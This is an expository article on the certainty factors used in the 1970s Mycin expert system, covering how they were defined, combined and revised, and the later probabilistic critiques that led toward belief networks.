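# Certainty factors in Mycin and the move to probabilistic decision systems

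## What was Mycin, and why did its rules need numbers?

Mycin was a computer program that advised doctors on treating severe infections, mainly blood infections and, later, meningitis. A group at Stanford University built it in the 1970s. It was an early expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge and applies it to individual cases. Most of Mycin's knowledge took the form of if-then rules. Its builders gave most of these rules a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that represents how strongly the evidence in the rule supports or opposes the conclusion.

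Other rule-based programs adopted certainty factors. In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, Heckerman (2016) calls them the standard approach to uncertainty in such systems, but argues that the approach is a poor one. Edward Shortliffe, who devised certainty factors with Bruce Buchanan, later accepted some of the criticism. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman recommend belief networks, which are graphs of uncertain variables with ordinary probabilities, as a way to overcome many of the method's limitations. Some later programs went further and used rules to build a probabilistic model of one person's decision. These programs handle uncertainty when they solve the model, rather than through numbers attached to the rules.

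### A consultant for infections

According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's collection of the project's papers, *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), Mycin grew out of a drug-safety project. Stanley Cohen, the head of clinical pharmacology at Stanford's medical school, was working on a system that warned of dangerous drug interactions, with help from Buchanan and from Shortliffe, who was then a medical student. The three began to plan a similar program that would monitor doctors' antibiotic prescriptions and flag the bad ones. They soon saw that recognising a bad prescription would require most of the knowledge needed to write a good one, so they changed the plan to a program that would advise doctors on what to prescribe. Stanton Axline, an infectious-disease physician who supplied much of the expertise, suggested the name Mycin, after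 a common ending in the names of antimicrobial drugs.

Physicians needed advice on prescribing antimicrobial drugs. The same chapter describes a 1972 study of a 500-bed community hospital, in which a panel of physicians and pharmacists reviewed the treatment of 340 patients on these drugs. The panel judged 13% of the decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational. Of the 112 patients who needed an antimicrobial but whose treatment the panel faulted, 62.5% had received the wrong drug for their condition.

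To choose a drug, a doctor must decide whether the patient has a significant infection, work out which organism is causing it, list the drugs that might work, and pick the best one for this patient. A laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify an organism for certain, and tests of which drugs kill it also take a day or two. A very sick patient can't wait that long, so the doctor has to act on early clues, such as how the bacteria take up a stain, what shape they have, whether they grow without oxygen, and where in the body the sample came from. To help doctors at that point, a program had to work without certainty.

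Mycin's rules captured this sort of clue. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* prints one in full: if an organism is gram-negative (a result of the standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is "suggestive evidence (.6)" that it is bacteroides. The 0.6 is the certainty factor, and the program chose the adjective from it. According to Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*, evidence was "strongly suggestive" from 0.8 upwards, "suggestive" from 0.4 up to 0.8, and "weakly suggestive" below that. Doctors could also qualify their own answers by typing a whole number from −10 to 10 after them, which the program divided by ten. Shortliffe preferred whole numbers because they were easier to enter and discouraged people from comparing them with probabilities.

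Mycin originally had 200 rules, and by 1978 it had almost 500. The program linked them afresh for each patient instead of following a fixed decision tree. It worked backwards from a goal, which AI researchers call backward chaining. Each consultation was an attempt to apply a single top-level rule: if some organism requires therapy, compile the drugs that might work and choose the best.

To settle the rule's condition, the program looked up the rules whose conclusions were relevant to it. It found one under which an organism requires therapy if it is causing significant disease. To determine whether this organism was doing so, the program looked up another list of rules, one of which depends on whether the organism came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule could supply the site of the culture, so the program asked the doctor. For laboratory findings, it asked the doctor first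 and used rules only if the doctor didn't know. If neither the rules nor the doctor could settle a condition, the program ignored the rule that contained it.

A doctor could trace the chain of rules behind a question by typing WHY. In a session that van Melle reproduces, the program asks whether the laboratory added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to a blood culture. Typing WHY brings up a rule that a yes is weak evidence (0.4) that the organism is a contaminant, picked up while someone was taking or handling the sample. A second WHY brings up the rule that an organism from a sterile source that is not a contaminant probably means significant disease (0.9). A third brings up the rule that such an organism definitely requires therapy (1.0). Each rule has its own number, so the program needed a way to carry uncertainty from the bottom of a chain to the top.

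### "Suggests" and "lends credence to"

An earlier Stanford program, DENDRAL, did not need numbers in its rules. Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum started it in the mid-1960s to work out the structure of unknown organic compounds from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules up and records the fragments. DENDRAL came to use if-then rules, an idea Mycin took from it, but its rules were categorical, so the conclusion always followed if the conditions held. According to the chapter *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* in *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, DENDRAL's builders could do without numbers because they largely ignored the statistical side of mass spectrometry, treating each event as something that either happens or doesn't, and nested the rules so that contradictory evidence never came up.

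Cohen and Axline used phrases such as "suggests" or "lends credence to" when they described what a set of observations meant. No one found a way to nest the medical rules that would keep them from conflicting, either. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* recounts how this changed the way the program had to run. If rules give certain conclusions, a program can stop at the first one that succeeds. If they only lend credence to a hypothesis, it has to try every rule that bears on that hypothesis and accumulate the evidence, for several hypotheses at once.

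Mycin's certainty factors can't be read as probabilities. In one display that van Melle reproduces, the possible identities of a single organism are E. coli (0.74), bacteroides (0.7), Klebsiella pneumoniae (0.4) and several others with smaller numbers. All the numbers together add up to about 2.5, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive identities can't add up to more than 1.

The group had nevertheless first planned to use probabilities, putting weights between 0 and 1 on the rules and combining them with Bayes' theorem, the traditional tool of medical diagnosis programs.

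### Bayes' theorem in odds

Bayes' theorem describes how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. The prior probability is the probability before the evidence comes in, and the posterior probability is the probability afterwards. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients with bacteria in their blood have streptococcus, so the prior probability of streptococcus is 0.1. A laboratory finding turns up in 84% of the streptococcus cases and 4% of the others, or 84 and 36 patients. Of these 120 patients, 84 have streptococcus, so the posterior probability is 84/120, or 0.7.

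The same calculation is shorter in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio, usually written λ, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false:

$$\lambda = \frac{p(e \mid h)}{p(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

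Here *h* is the hypothesis and *e* the evidence. In the example λ is 84/4, or 21. Bayes' theorem then takes the form

$$\text{posterior odds} = \lambda \times \text{prior odds}$$

which gives 21 × 1/9, or odds of 7 to 3, and that is a probability of 0.7 again. Heckerman uses this form because it separates two things that a bare probability runs together. The prior odds hold what was believed beforehand, and λ measures how far the evidence shifts that belief. A λ above 1 favours the hypothesis, one below 1 counts against it, and a λ of exactly 1 leaves everything as it was.

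Suppose there is another finding, with a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying again gives odds of 7 to 1, or a probability of 0.875. This is correct if the two findings are conditionally independent, meaning that among streptococcus cases, and also among the rest, knowing one finding doesn't change the probability of the other. If the new finding is a second technician's reading of the same slide, it mostly repeats the first, and the probability should hardly move from 0.7.

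Without some assumption of independence, Bayes' theorem requires a probability for every combination of findings. Ten yes-or-no findings can combine in 1,024 ways, which means 1,023 separate probabilities for each disease, since the last follows from the others. If the findings are conditionally independent given the disease, ten probabilities per disease are enough.

### Why the group gave it up

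Shortliffe and Buchanan set out their reasons in a 1975 paper, *A Model of Inexact Reasoning in Medicine*, which the 1984 book reprints. One was a shortage of data. Stanford's hospital had data showing, for instance, that 82% of its E. coli samples were sensitive to the drug gentamicin in the test tube, but figures were lacking for how often each organism goes with each combination of stain, shape, body site and patient history. Even Adams, in a critical analysis from 1976, *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, begins by granting that practical difficulties limit the theorem's usefulness, chiefly the lack of adequate data for the probabilities it requires.

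The usual workaround was to assume independence. Heckerman describes the simple scheme that medical programs were using, known as "idiot Bayes", which assumes that the patient has exactly one of the possible diseases and that all findings are conditionally independent given each disease. Symptoms are often related in ways that violate the independence assumption, and Adams remarks that nobody could be sure how much harm the approximation did. Adams adds that realistic problems require an unmanageable number of estimates even with this approximation.

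When hospital records are too thin to supply probabilities, an obvious answer is to ask doctors to estimate them. On the subjectivist view, a probability is a person's degree of belief, so it doesn't have to come from a table of frequencies. By the time Adams wrote, several researchers had tried eliciting estimates directly from experienced physicians. Mycin's builders had little ground to object to this, since most of the numbers in their own rules also came from expert judgment.

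Shortliffe and Buchanan replied that the main trouble was which probabilities Bayes' theorem requires, rather than where they come from. An expert can put a rough weight on a rule that goes from a finding to a disease. Bayes' theorem also requires the probability of the finding given the disease, so someone would have to obtain this inverse for every rule. Worse, it requires the probability of each finding given the disease and the other findings already seen, which means stating explicitly how all the rules are related. They thought this unworkable for a large set of hypotheses, even with subjective estimates. They added that because the estimates would be rough, even a rigorous use of the theorem might not give accurate answers.

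The point about inverses now looks weak. Heckerman cites work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that found people are usually more comfortable judging from cause to effect. Physicians would rather estimate how often a disease produces a symptom than how strongly the symptom points to the disease. This preference makes sense because how often meningitis causes a stiff neck is fairly stable, whereas the chance that a stiff neck means meningitis depends on how common meningitis is and on what other illnesses are going around. So the numbers that Bayes' theorem requires may have been the easier ones to get.

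The point about relations among findings is much harder to dismiss, because twenty findings that bear on the same organism form 190 pairs, as well as larger groups. It is a separate question whether certainty factors remove the need to know how the findings are related or just leave those relations out. Adams concluded that a substantial part of the scheme is equivalent to probability theory with independence assumed.

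A practical wish to add rules one at a time lay behind all this. The group developed rules by talking through difficult patients with the doctors, picking out single facts as they came up, and writing each one down as a rule, after finding it useless to ask the doctors for everything they knew. Shortliffe could then use a running prototype to show Cohen and Axline the consequences of the rules they had stated at each meeting. When someone added a rule, the system listed it under whatever it drew conclusions about, and the rule was ready for use without anyone having to specify how it related to the others. In a full Bayesian model, anyone adding a finding would have to consider how it depends on every finding already there. The group wanted this modularity, the freedom to apply a rule without regard to what else is known, at least as much as it wanted good numbers. *The Evolution of MYCIN's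 Rule Form* describes certainty factors as a response to the desire to handle uncertainty "while attempting to keep knowledge modular and in rules".

Patrick Suppes, a philosopher on Shortliffe's thesis committee, pressed the group to relate its numbers to conventional probability. He also asked whether the group meant to model how expert physicians do think or how they ought to think. The group answered that it intended neither and was trying to build a program that performed well and that doctors could understand. This is a reasonable aim for an engineering project, but it does not settle what a number such as 0.7 means.

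### The expert who refused 0.3

Shortliffe and Buchanan concluded from one case in the 1975 paper that the numbers could not be probabilities. The case concerns the expert's rule that an organism is likely to be a streptococcus if it is gram-positive (the opposite result on the staining test), round, and growing in chains. The expert put the strength of this conclusion at 0.7.

If the 0.7 in this rule is a probability, an organism with the three findings has a 0.7 chance of being streptococcus and a 0.3 chance of being something else. The expert might accept the 0.7 as a probability but objected to the 0.3, because it seemed to make the stain, the shape and the chains evidence against streptococcus, when they were only evidence for it, to degree 0.7.

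A strict subjectivist would call this incoherent, because anyone who gives a proposition a probability of 0.7 must give its denial 0.3. Shortliffe and Buchanan considered the charge of irrationality but preferred to read the expert's number as a judgement of how much the evidence supports the conclusion, rather than as a probability. For a theory of such judgements they turned to philosophers of science, who had been asking for decades what it means for evidence to support a hypothesis. They cited Rudolf Carnap, who had distinguished probability as long-run frequency from probability as degree of confirmation. They also took from Rom Harré the argument that disconfirmation needs its own measure, because evidence that slightly favours a hypothesis often gives no support to the contrary one.

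Carnap's own degree of confirmation doesn't support the argument here, because it obeys the axioms of probability. A hypothesis confirmed to 0.7 does leave 0.3 for its negation. In a new preface to *Logical Foundations of Probability* in 1962, Carnap drew a more useful distinction between how firm a hypothesis is in the light of the evidence and how much firmer the evidence has made it. In the invented figures above, the finding raised the probability of streptococcus from 0.1 to 0.7 and so lowered the probability of everything else from 0.9 to 0.3. The 0.3 is what remains of the earlier doubt about streptococcus, not support for the other organisms, which all became less probable.

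The expert had a point, and the case is a reason not to read the 0.7 as a posterior probability. A Bayesian can accept this and still use probability theory to express what the expert meant, because the likelihood ratio measures change in belief.

Following Harré, Shortliffe and Buchanan measured belief and disbelief in a hypothesis separately, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and computed the certainty factor from the two numbers. Shortliffe notes that, under their definitions, the certainty factors of a hypothesis and its negation differ only in sign. Evidence that counts 0.7 for streptococcus therefore counts −0.7 for "not streptococcus", rather than the 0.3 that the expert wouldn't accept.

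## How are certainty factors defined and combined?

### Measures of belief and disbelief

Shortliffe and Buchanan defined their two measures in terms of an expert's own probabilities. Write P(h) for the prior probability that the expert gives a hypothesis, and P(h|e) for the posterior probability. If P(h) is the expert's belief in the hypothesis, 1 − P(h) is the disbelief. Evidence that raises the probability uses up some of this disbelief, and the measure of belief, MB, is the fraction it uses up:

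$$MB = \frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h)}{1 - P(h)}$$

Evidence that lowers the probability takes away some of the earlier belief, and the measure of disbelief, MD, is the fraction it takes away:

$$MD = \frac{P(h) - P(h \mid e)}{P(h)}$$

Each measure is 0 when the evidence points the other way. The certainty factor is the difference between them:

$$CF = MB - MD$$

Suppose an expert gives streptococcus a probability of 0.2, and the laboratory findings raise it to 0.76. Disbelief falls from 0.8 to 0.24, a drop of 70%, so the measure of belief (MB) is 0.7, the measure of disbelief (MD) is 0 and the certainty factor is 0.7. The same findings lower the probability of "not streptococcus" from 0.8 to 0.24, so its MD is 0.7 and its certainty factor is −0.7.

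The probability that results from applying a certainty factor depends on the prior. A factor of 0.7 removes 70% of the initial disbelief, so it raises a prior of 0.2 to 0.76 and a prior of 0.5 to 0.85.

The subtraction in the last formula matters only when some of the evidence supports the hypothesis and some opposes it. For a single piece of evidence, one of the two measures is always 0 because, as van der Gaag notes in *The Certainty Factor Model and its Basis in Probability Theory*, the same evidence can't both confirm and disconfirm a hypothesis.

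Most of the numbers came from expert judgement and not from these formulas, so the definitions mainly explained what the numbers were supposed to mean. Shortliffe and Buchanan also wrote a set of functions to combine the numbers on individual rules into one number for a conclusion that rested on several rules. Van der Gaag treats these functions as approximations to the values that the definitions would give if all the probabilities were known.

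Mycin's own output shows that the approximation could be poor. Shortliffe observes that the certainty factors in favour of mutually exclusive hypotheses can't add up to more than 1. This follows from the definitions, because a positive certainty factor is never larger than the posterior probability. But the numbers in van Melle's display add up to about 2.5, so either the experts' numbers did not fit the definitions or the functions did not preserve the definitions. Heckerman later showed, in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN’s Certainty Factors*, that the original definition is inconsistent with the functions.

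### What the functions had to do

Shortliffe and Buchanan could not derive the functions from known probabilities, so they started from a list of criteria, set out in their 1975 paper. Under the criteria for the limits of the scale, each new piece of supporting evidence should raise MB towards 1, but MB should reach 1 only if some piece of evidence proves the hypothesis. MD should behave the same way for evidence against the hypothesis. If one finding proves the hypothesis, MD becomes 0, however much contrary evidence there is. If one finding proves the hypothesis and another disproves it, the evidence is contradictory and the certainty factor is undefined.

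They also required commutativity, meaning that the order in which evidence arrives must not affect the result. Mycin kept a list of the rules that could settle each question, and Shortliffe describes the order of the rules in those lists as arbitrary. If order had affected the numbers, adding a rule at the top of a list rather than the bottom could have changed the diagnosis.

The remaining criterion is that the numbers should not change when nobody knows whether a finding is present. A doctor who answers "unknown" therefore neither strengthens nor weakens a hypothesis.

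Van der Gaag (1989), in *A Conceptual Model for Inexact Reasoning in Rule-Based Systems*, adds two properties that such functions ought to have. The result should not depend on how the rules are grouped when they are combined, and raising an input should never lower the output.

### From conditions to a conclusion

An invented consultation shows how the functions work. Mycin is identifying an organism grown from a throat culture. It tests the 0.7 rule for streptococcus, which requires a gram-positive stain, a round shape and growth in chains. The doctor is sure about the stain but less sure about the shape and the chains, and so types an 8 after "coccus" (a round bacterium) and a 6 after "chains". Mycin stores the three findings with certainty factors of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6.

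The rule joins its conditions with "and", and for these Mycin takes the smallest number, here 0.6. Shortliffe and Buchanan argued that belief in a combination is only as good as belief in its least certain part. The program then multiplies this minimum by the rule's own certainty factor:

$$0.7 \times \min(1.0,\ 0.8,\ 0.6) = 0.42$$

A condition can also contain an "or", in which case the program takes the largest number. If the rule had accepted either chains or pairs, and the doctor had put chains at 0.6 and pairs at 0.3, the condition would have counted as 0.6.

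Only the weakest condition affects the minimum. The doctor's doubt about the shape does not change the result here, which would still be 0.42 if the doctor had been certain that the organism was round.

Multiplication also carries uncertainty along a chain of rules, which is serial combination. The conclusion of the first rule becomes evidence for the second, and its certainty factor takes the place of the doctor's answer:

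$$CF(\text{conclusion}) = CF(\text{rule}) \times \max(0,\ CF(\text{evidence}))$$

The maximum with 0 matters when the evidence has a negative certainty factor. If the organism is probably not gram-positive, the streptococcus rule contributes nothing, although a microbiologist would count the stain as evidence against streptococcus. Capturing this requires another rule with a negative certainty factor.

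Van der Gaag works through an example in which the minimum and the product interact. One rule establishes an intermediate conclusion with a certainty factor of 0.72. The next rule has a certainty factor of 0.5 and requires both that conclusion and a finding to which the user has assigned 0.40. The smaller of the two values is 0.40, and multiplying it by 0.5 gives 0.20. The result would be the same if the intermediate conclusion had any other value above 0.40.

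According to Shortliffe, the most common kind of condition in Mycin's rules, which tests whether something has a given value, returns the certainty factor for that value. So does the kind that tests whether something is believed to be false. Most others return only true or false, and true counts as 1.0. One of these tests whether the organism *might* be, say, streptococcus, and is true if the certainty factor is at least −0.2. A hypothesis with no evidence behind it meets this condition, which then counts as 1.0, so a rule that uses it can draw its conclusion at full strength.

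### The 0.2 threshold

Mycin treated a condition as false if its certainty factor was 0.2 or less, and dropped the rule without checking the conditions after it. In the throat culture example, the rule would give 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, in favour of streptococcus if the doctor typed 3 after "chains", but would add no support if the doctor typed 2.

This jump is not part of the theory in the 1975 paper. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes it as a way to prune the search and gives two reasons for it. First, it avoids wasted questions. If the program accepted a weak first condition, it would go on to evaluate the second, perhaps through a long series of other rules and more questions to the doctor. Because the program takes the minimum, the later conditions could not raise the total above the weak first one. Second, such a rule would hardly matter even if no questions were needed. With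 a premise at 0.2, the streptococcus rule could add at most 0.14.

These reasons justify having a threshold, but not the specific value of 0.2, which Shortliffe says the group selected empirically. The group later discussed letting individual rules set their own threshold but never implemented the idea. *TMYCIN Expert System Tool*, a guide to a later program for building systems of this kind, describes an "and" that also uses a 0.2 threshold. It fails if any clause falls below that value and otherwise returns the minimum.

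In the early 1980s Jerry Wallis, another member of the Stanford group, used the threshold to cut off whole lines of reasoning. Suppose three rules with certainty factors of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7 form a chain leading to the program's goal. Even if the evidence at the bottom is certain, the chain can give the goal a certainty factor of at most 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.196. This is below the threshold, so the program has no reason to ask the doctor about anything that bears on the bottom of the chain. But another goal may depend on one of the intermediate conclusions through a stronger chain. Wallis therefore proposed recording how thoroughly the program had already investigated each conclusion, so that it could determine when to investigate again.

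The 0.2 threshold applies to a conclusion when another rule uses it as a condition. A rule can still contribute less than 0.2 to a conclusion. Mycin kept these small contributions and combined them with other evidence, so several together could raise a conclusion above the threshold.

### Two rules for the same hypothesis

In the throat-culture case, suppose another rule, based on the site of the culture, also supports streptococcus and contributes 0.5. Adding 0.42 and 0.5 would give 0.92, but simple addition would soon take the total past 1. Shortliffe and Buchanan went back to the idea that MB is a share of disbelief. The first rule removed 42% of the disbelief, leaving 58%. The second removes half of what is left, or 29%, and the total is 0.71. For two positive certainty factors *x* and *y*, parallel combination is therefore

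$$x + y(1 - x)$$

Starting with the site gives the same answer, since 0.5 + 0.42 × 0.5 is also 0.71. More rules can follow in any order, and each adds its share of the remaining distance to 1. The total reaches 1 only if one of the rules is certain. Two rules against a hypothesis combine in the same way, with the sign reversed.

### Contrary evidence and van Melle's revision

Now a third rule adds evidence of −0.3, because the patient has been taking a drug that usually kills streptococci. In the original scheme, Mycin kept separate running totals of the evidence for and against each hypothesis, then subtracted the total against from the total for at the end. Here the totals are 0.71 for and 0.3 against, so the certainty factor of streptococcus is 0.41.

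The program had to keep both totals to satisfy commutativity. Suppose it had kept only the net figure after each rule, and the rule about the drug had come second. That rule would have lowered the figure from 0.42 to 0.12, and the rule about the site would then have raised it to 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.88, or 0.56. The same three rules would have given 0.41 in another order.

Bill van Melle changed the method in about 1977, partly because storing two numbers for every hypothesis took up computing resources and partly because a single contrary rule could cancel most of the support from many others. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the example of eight or nine rules that favour a hypothesis, with certainty factors between 0.4 and 0.8. Together they bring its support to about 0.999. If one rule then counts against the hypothesis at 0.8, the result is 0.999 − 0.8, or 0.199, which is just below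 the threshold, so any rule that depended on the hypothesis would treat it as unknown. The group found that this occasionally led Mycin to wrong inferences.

The problem comes from subtracting values near the top of the scale. Support of 0.99 leaves 1% of the disbelief, and raising it to 0.999, which leaves 0.1%, takes a good deal more evidence. Yet that increase adds only 0.009 to the result of the subtraction. So once a few rules have brought total support close to 1, further support does almost nothing to offset a contrary rule.

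Van Melle divided the difference by the part of the scale that the smaller of the two totals leaves over:

$$CF = \frac{MB - MD}{1 - \min(MB, MD)}$$

In the example, 0.199 divided by 0.2 is about 0.99, so one contrary rule now barely reduces the support of eight or nine others. Four contrary rules of 0.8 lower the figure to about 0.38, and a fifth makes it negative. The revision makes less practical difference when the evidence is more evenly matched. Combining certainty factors of 0.55 and −0.5 gives 0.1 instead of 0.05, and both results are below the threshold.

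The certainty factor of a single piece of evidence stays as it was, because one of the measures is then 0 and the divisor is 1. The program can also work with certainty factors alone and forget about MB and MD. In Heckerman's compact form, the revised function for two certainty factors *x* and *y* is

$$
\begin{cases}
x + y - xy & \text{if both are 0 or more} \\
x + y + xy & \text{if both are negative} \\
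\dfrac{x + y}{1 - \min(|x|, |y|)} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

For the throat culture, support of 0.71 and a contrary rule of 0.3 now give 0.41/0.7, or 0.59. If the contrary rule, about the drug, is applied second, the value falls from 0.42 to 0.12/0.7, or 0.17, and the rule about the site then raises it to 0.59. The order no longer affects the result, even though the program stores one number instead of two. Van der Gaag credits the statistician David Spiegelhalter with showing that the function gives the same result regardless of order or grouping.

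The revised function also meets the criterion about proof. If *x* is 1 and *y* is −0.8, the result is 0.2/0.2, which is 1, so evidence that proves a hypothesis outweighs anything short of disproof. If *x* is 1 and *y* is −1, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined, as specified in the 1975 paper for contradictory evidence. From about 1977 the revision was part of every system built with EMYCIN, the general-purpose version of Mycin without its medical knowledge. Heckerman later proved that this version of parallel combination follows exactly from Bayes' theorem if one interprets a certainty factor as a rescaled likelihood ratio.

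Mycin could now use its conclusion about the organism in other rules. One rule that Shortliffe prints concludes, with a certainty factor of 0.8, that the organism is not in the subtype called group D if the culture came from the throat and the organism is streptococcus. Before testing the second condition, Mycin tries all the rules that bear on the organism's identity, so it uses the final certainty factor rather than a partial one. The two conditions have certainty factors of 1.0 and 0.59. Mycin takes the minimum, 0.59, and multiplies it by 0.8 to get 0.47. The original function would have given 0.33 for the same chain.

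### How quickly weak evidence adds up

Parallel combination approaches 1 quickly, even when each rule is weak. If all the rules have the same certainty factor, the totals are as follows:

| Certainty factor of each rule | 2 rules | 3 rules | 5 rules | 10 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Ten rules with a certainty factor of 0.2 each combine to give 0.89. Eight are enough to pass 0.8, the level at which Mycin called the evidence in a single rule "strongly suggestive". That result may be right if the findings are independent and badly wrong if they mostly repeat one another, but the function combines them the same way in both cases.

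Mitch Model pointed out the problem to the group while studying certainty factors for another program, HASP/SIAP, which interpreted sonar signals. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* mentions damping factors as a possible remedy, but nobody devised any, and the problem never became serious in Mycin's own field. The chapter contrasts this with PROSPECTOR, a geological expert system from the research institute SRI, which used likelihood ratios. These have no upper limit, so values did not cluster near a maximum when the evidence was strong.

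In early 1976, members of the Mycin project argued over rules that were too weak to matter individually. Victor Yu was writing the meningitis rules, which drew on clinical signs that were often only weak evidence of which organism was responsible. Yu gave many of these rules certainty factors such as 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15 and relied on parallel combination to raise the right organisms above the threshold. Two rules of 0.1 combine to 0.19, which is still below the threshold, but a third raises the total to 0.27, and a condition that had counted as false becomes true.

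Carli Scott, who summarised the discussion for the group, was satisfied with this. Scott thought it resembled how clinicians gather many small clues and then decide whether they add up to enough to treat for an organism. Bill Clancey, then a student on the project, objected. Mycin treated a certainty factor of 0.2 or less as "not known", and Clancey didn't see how a rule could be a self-contained piece of knowledge if its conclusion counted as unknown. Clancey suspected that Yu's rules worked only because certain groups of them succeeded together, and that each group was really one rule split into pieces. The function would also add up combinations that no doctor would find plausible.

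Clancey wanted rules that grouped the small observations sensibly, with a larger certainty factor for each group. Yu answered that the observations were independent, which would make it reasonable to score them separately. Yu also thought writing out the combinations would take far too many rules. Six such observations can occur in 63 combinations, not counting the case in which all are absent. Clancey accepted that the number of rules was a valid concern but thought the extra rules were worthwhile to ensure that the program combined only plausible sets of observations.

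### One rule or several

Mycin's format sometimes determined this choice. A rule could not have the form "if A or B or C, then D", so the rule writer had to write three rules, one for each condition. If all the rules are certain, this makes no difference, because any one of them proves D. With certainty factors below 1, all three rules can succeed for the same patient, and each then adds to the certainty of D.

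Suppose a hypothetical rule treats a burn, a surgical wound or a catheter as evidence of 0.5 for some organism. A patient with all three would get 0.5, because the program takes the highest certainty among the conditions and multiplies it by 0.5. Three separate rules of 0.5 would give the same patient 0.88, which is too high if the expert meant that any one of the three opens a route for infection and the others add little.

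The author could lower the number on each rule to about 0.21, which would bring the total for all three back to 0.5. But a patient with only a burn would then get 0.21, and the expert's figure for that patient is also 0.5, so no single number on the three rules fits both patients.

Scott found that one could get around the restriction by putting the whole "or" inside an "and" with a single clause, which Mycin allowed. The program would then take the maximum, as the expert intended. The group could easily have changed the program to accept an "or" directly, but according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* they never did because no clear need arose.

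Splitting a rule that joins two findings with "and" into two separate rules also changes the result. Van der Gaag criticises Shortliffe and Buchanan for using the same symbol for both forms, as if they were equivalent. Suppose a round shape counts as evidence of 0.5 for streptococcus under one rule, and growth in chains counts the same under another. Together the rules give 0.75, but an expert asked about the two findings as a pair might well choose a different number. If the laboratory can report only the shape, the separate rules still give 0.5, while a rule that requires both findings gives no evidence.

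## What does a certainty factor mean in terms of probability?

In 1976 Adams derived Mycin's parallel functions from the definitions of MB and MD, given some very strong assumptions about independence. In the 1980s David Heckerman started from the functions instead and asked what a certainty factor would have to be for them to be correct. He arrived at a rescaled likelihood ratio, which differs from both the definition in the 1975 paper and what the group asked its experts for.

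### What follows from independence

Adams began by turning the measure of belief round with Bayes' theorem. MB is the share of disbelief that a finding removes, so 1 − MB is the share it leaves, and this equals a ratio of two probabilities:

$$1 - MB = \frac{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}{P(e)}$$

The numerator is how often the finding occurs in patients without the disease, and the denominator is how often it occurs in all patients. If two findings are independent, the chance of seeing both is the product of their separate chances, so the ratios multiply too, and the two findings together leave (1 − MB₁)(1 − MB₂) of the disbelief. This is Mycin's parallel combination in another form. The same argument works for MD, with patients who have the disease in the numerator. So Shortliffe and Buchanan did not need to postulate these functions, except for the special treatment of evidence that proves or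 disproves a hypothesis.

But the ratio contains two probabilities, so the findings have to be independent both among patients without the disease and among all patients. The second condition is odd because if fever and cough are both more common in people with pneumonia, then people with a fever are more likely than others to have pneumonia, and so more likely to cough. Adams remarks that most researchers in the field assumed independence within each disease but not in the population as a whole.

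The assumptions also limit which numbers an expert may use. If two findings are independent among all patients and among those with the disease, then

$$P(h \mid e_1 \text{ and } e_2) = \frac{P(h \mid e_1)\,P(h \mid e_2)}{P(h)}$$

Suppose the prior probability is 1/11 and the first finding has an MB of 0.7. That finding raises the probability to 8/11, eight times the prior. The second finding can multiply it by no more than 11/8, because otherwise the result would exceed 1. Its MB can therefore be at most 0.0375 (Adams prints 0.035). If the first finding proves the hypothesis, no independent second finding can have an MB above 0. Mycin's experts chose their numbers one rule at a time and didn't know of this limit, and Adams points out that the 1975 paper doesn't mention it.

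Adams also objected to using certainty factors to rank hypotheses. Suppose the same evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and that of another from 0.2 to 0.8. The first is still more probable, but its certainty factor is 0.5, because the evidence removed half of the disbelief in it, while the second's is 0.75, because the evidence removed three quarters. A program that picks the hypothesis with the highest certainty factor would therefore pick the less probable one.

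This can't happen if the prior probabilities are equal. *A Comparative Analysis of the Empirical Validity of Two Rule Based Belief Languages* (1992) cites earlier research in which certainty factors and a Bayesian method ranked hypotheses alike under certain independence assumptions. Independence between findings wouldn't fix Adams's example, though, because it has a single body of evidence and the error comes from the unequal priors.

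Mycin's builders conceded the point in part. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the model would be open to doubt if Mycin had needed to name a single best diagnosis, but it only had to produce a group of leading ones. Shortliffe had listed several of the same problems in an internal memo in January 1976, before Adams's paper appeared, with help from a medical student, Dana Ludwig. The memo outlined five alternative models and argued for carefully considering one that used prior probabilities alongside the certainty factors. The group never implemented it, partly for lack of time but mostly because Mycin was already making good decisions. Some members also preferred to ask experts for one number per rule rather than two.

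### Why the 1975 definition depends on order

If a certainty factor is read as the proportion of disbelief or belief that a piece of evidence removes, the final probability can depend on the order of the evidence. In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN’s Certainty Factors*, Heckerman takes a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.4 and two pieces of evidence, with certainty factors of 0.7 and −0.5. Applying the 0.7 first removes 70% of the disbelief and raises the probability to 0.82. The −0.5 then removes half of the belief, which leaves 0.41. In the other order, the −0.5 lowers the probability to 0.2, and the 0.7 then raises it to 0.76.

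Mycin's output did not vary in this way, because the program combined the certainty factors directly, without converting them back to probabilities. Van Melle's revised function gives 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, in either order, so it meets the requirement that order shouldn't matter, even though the definition does not.

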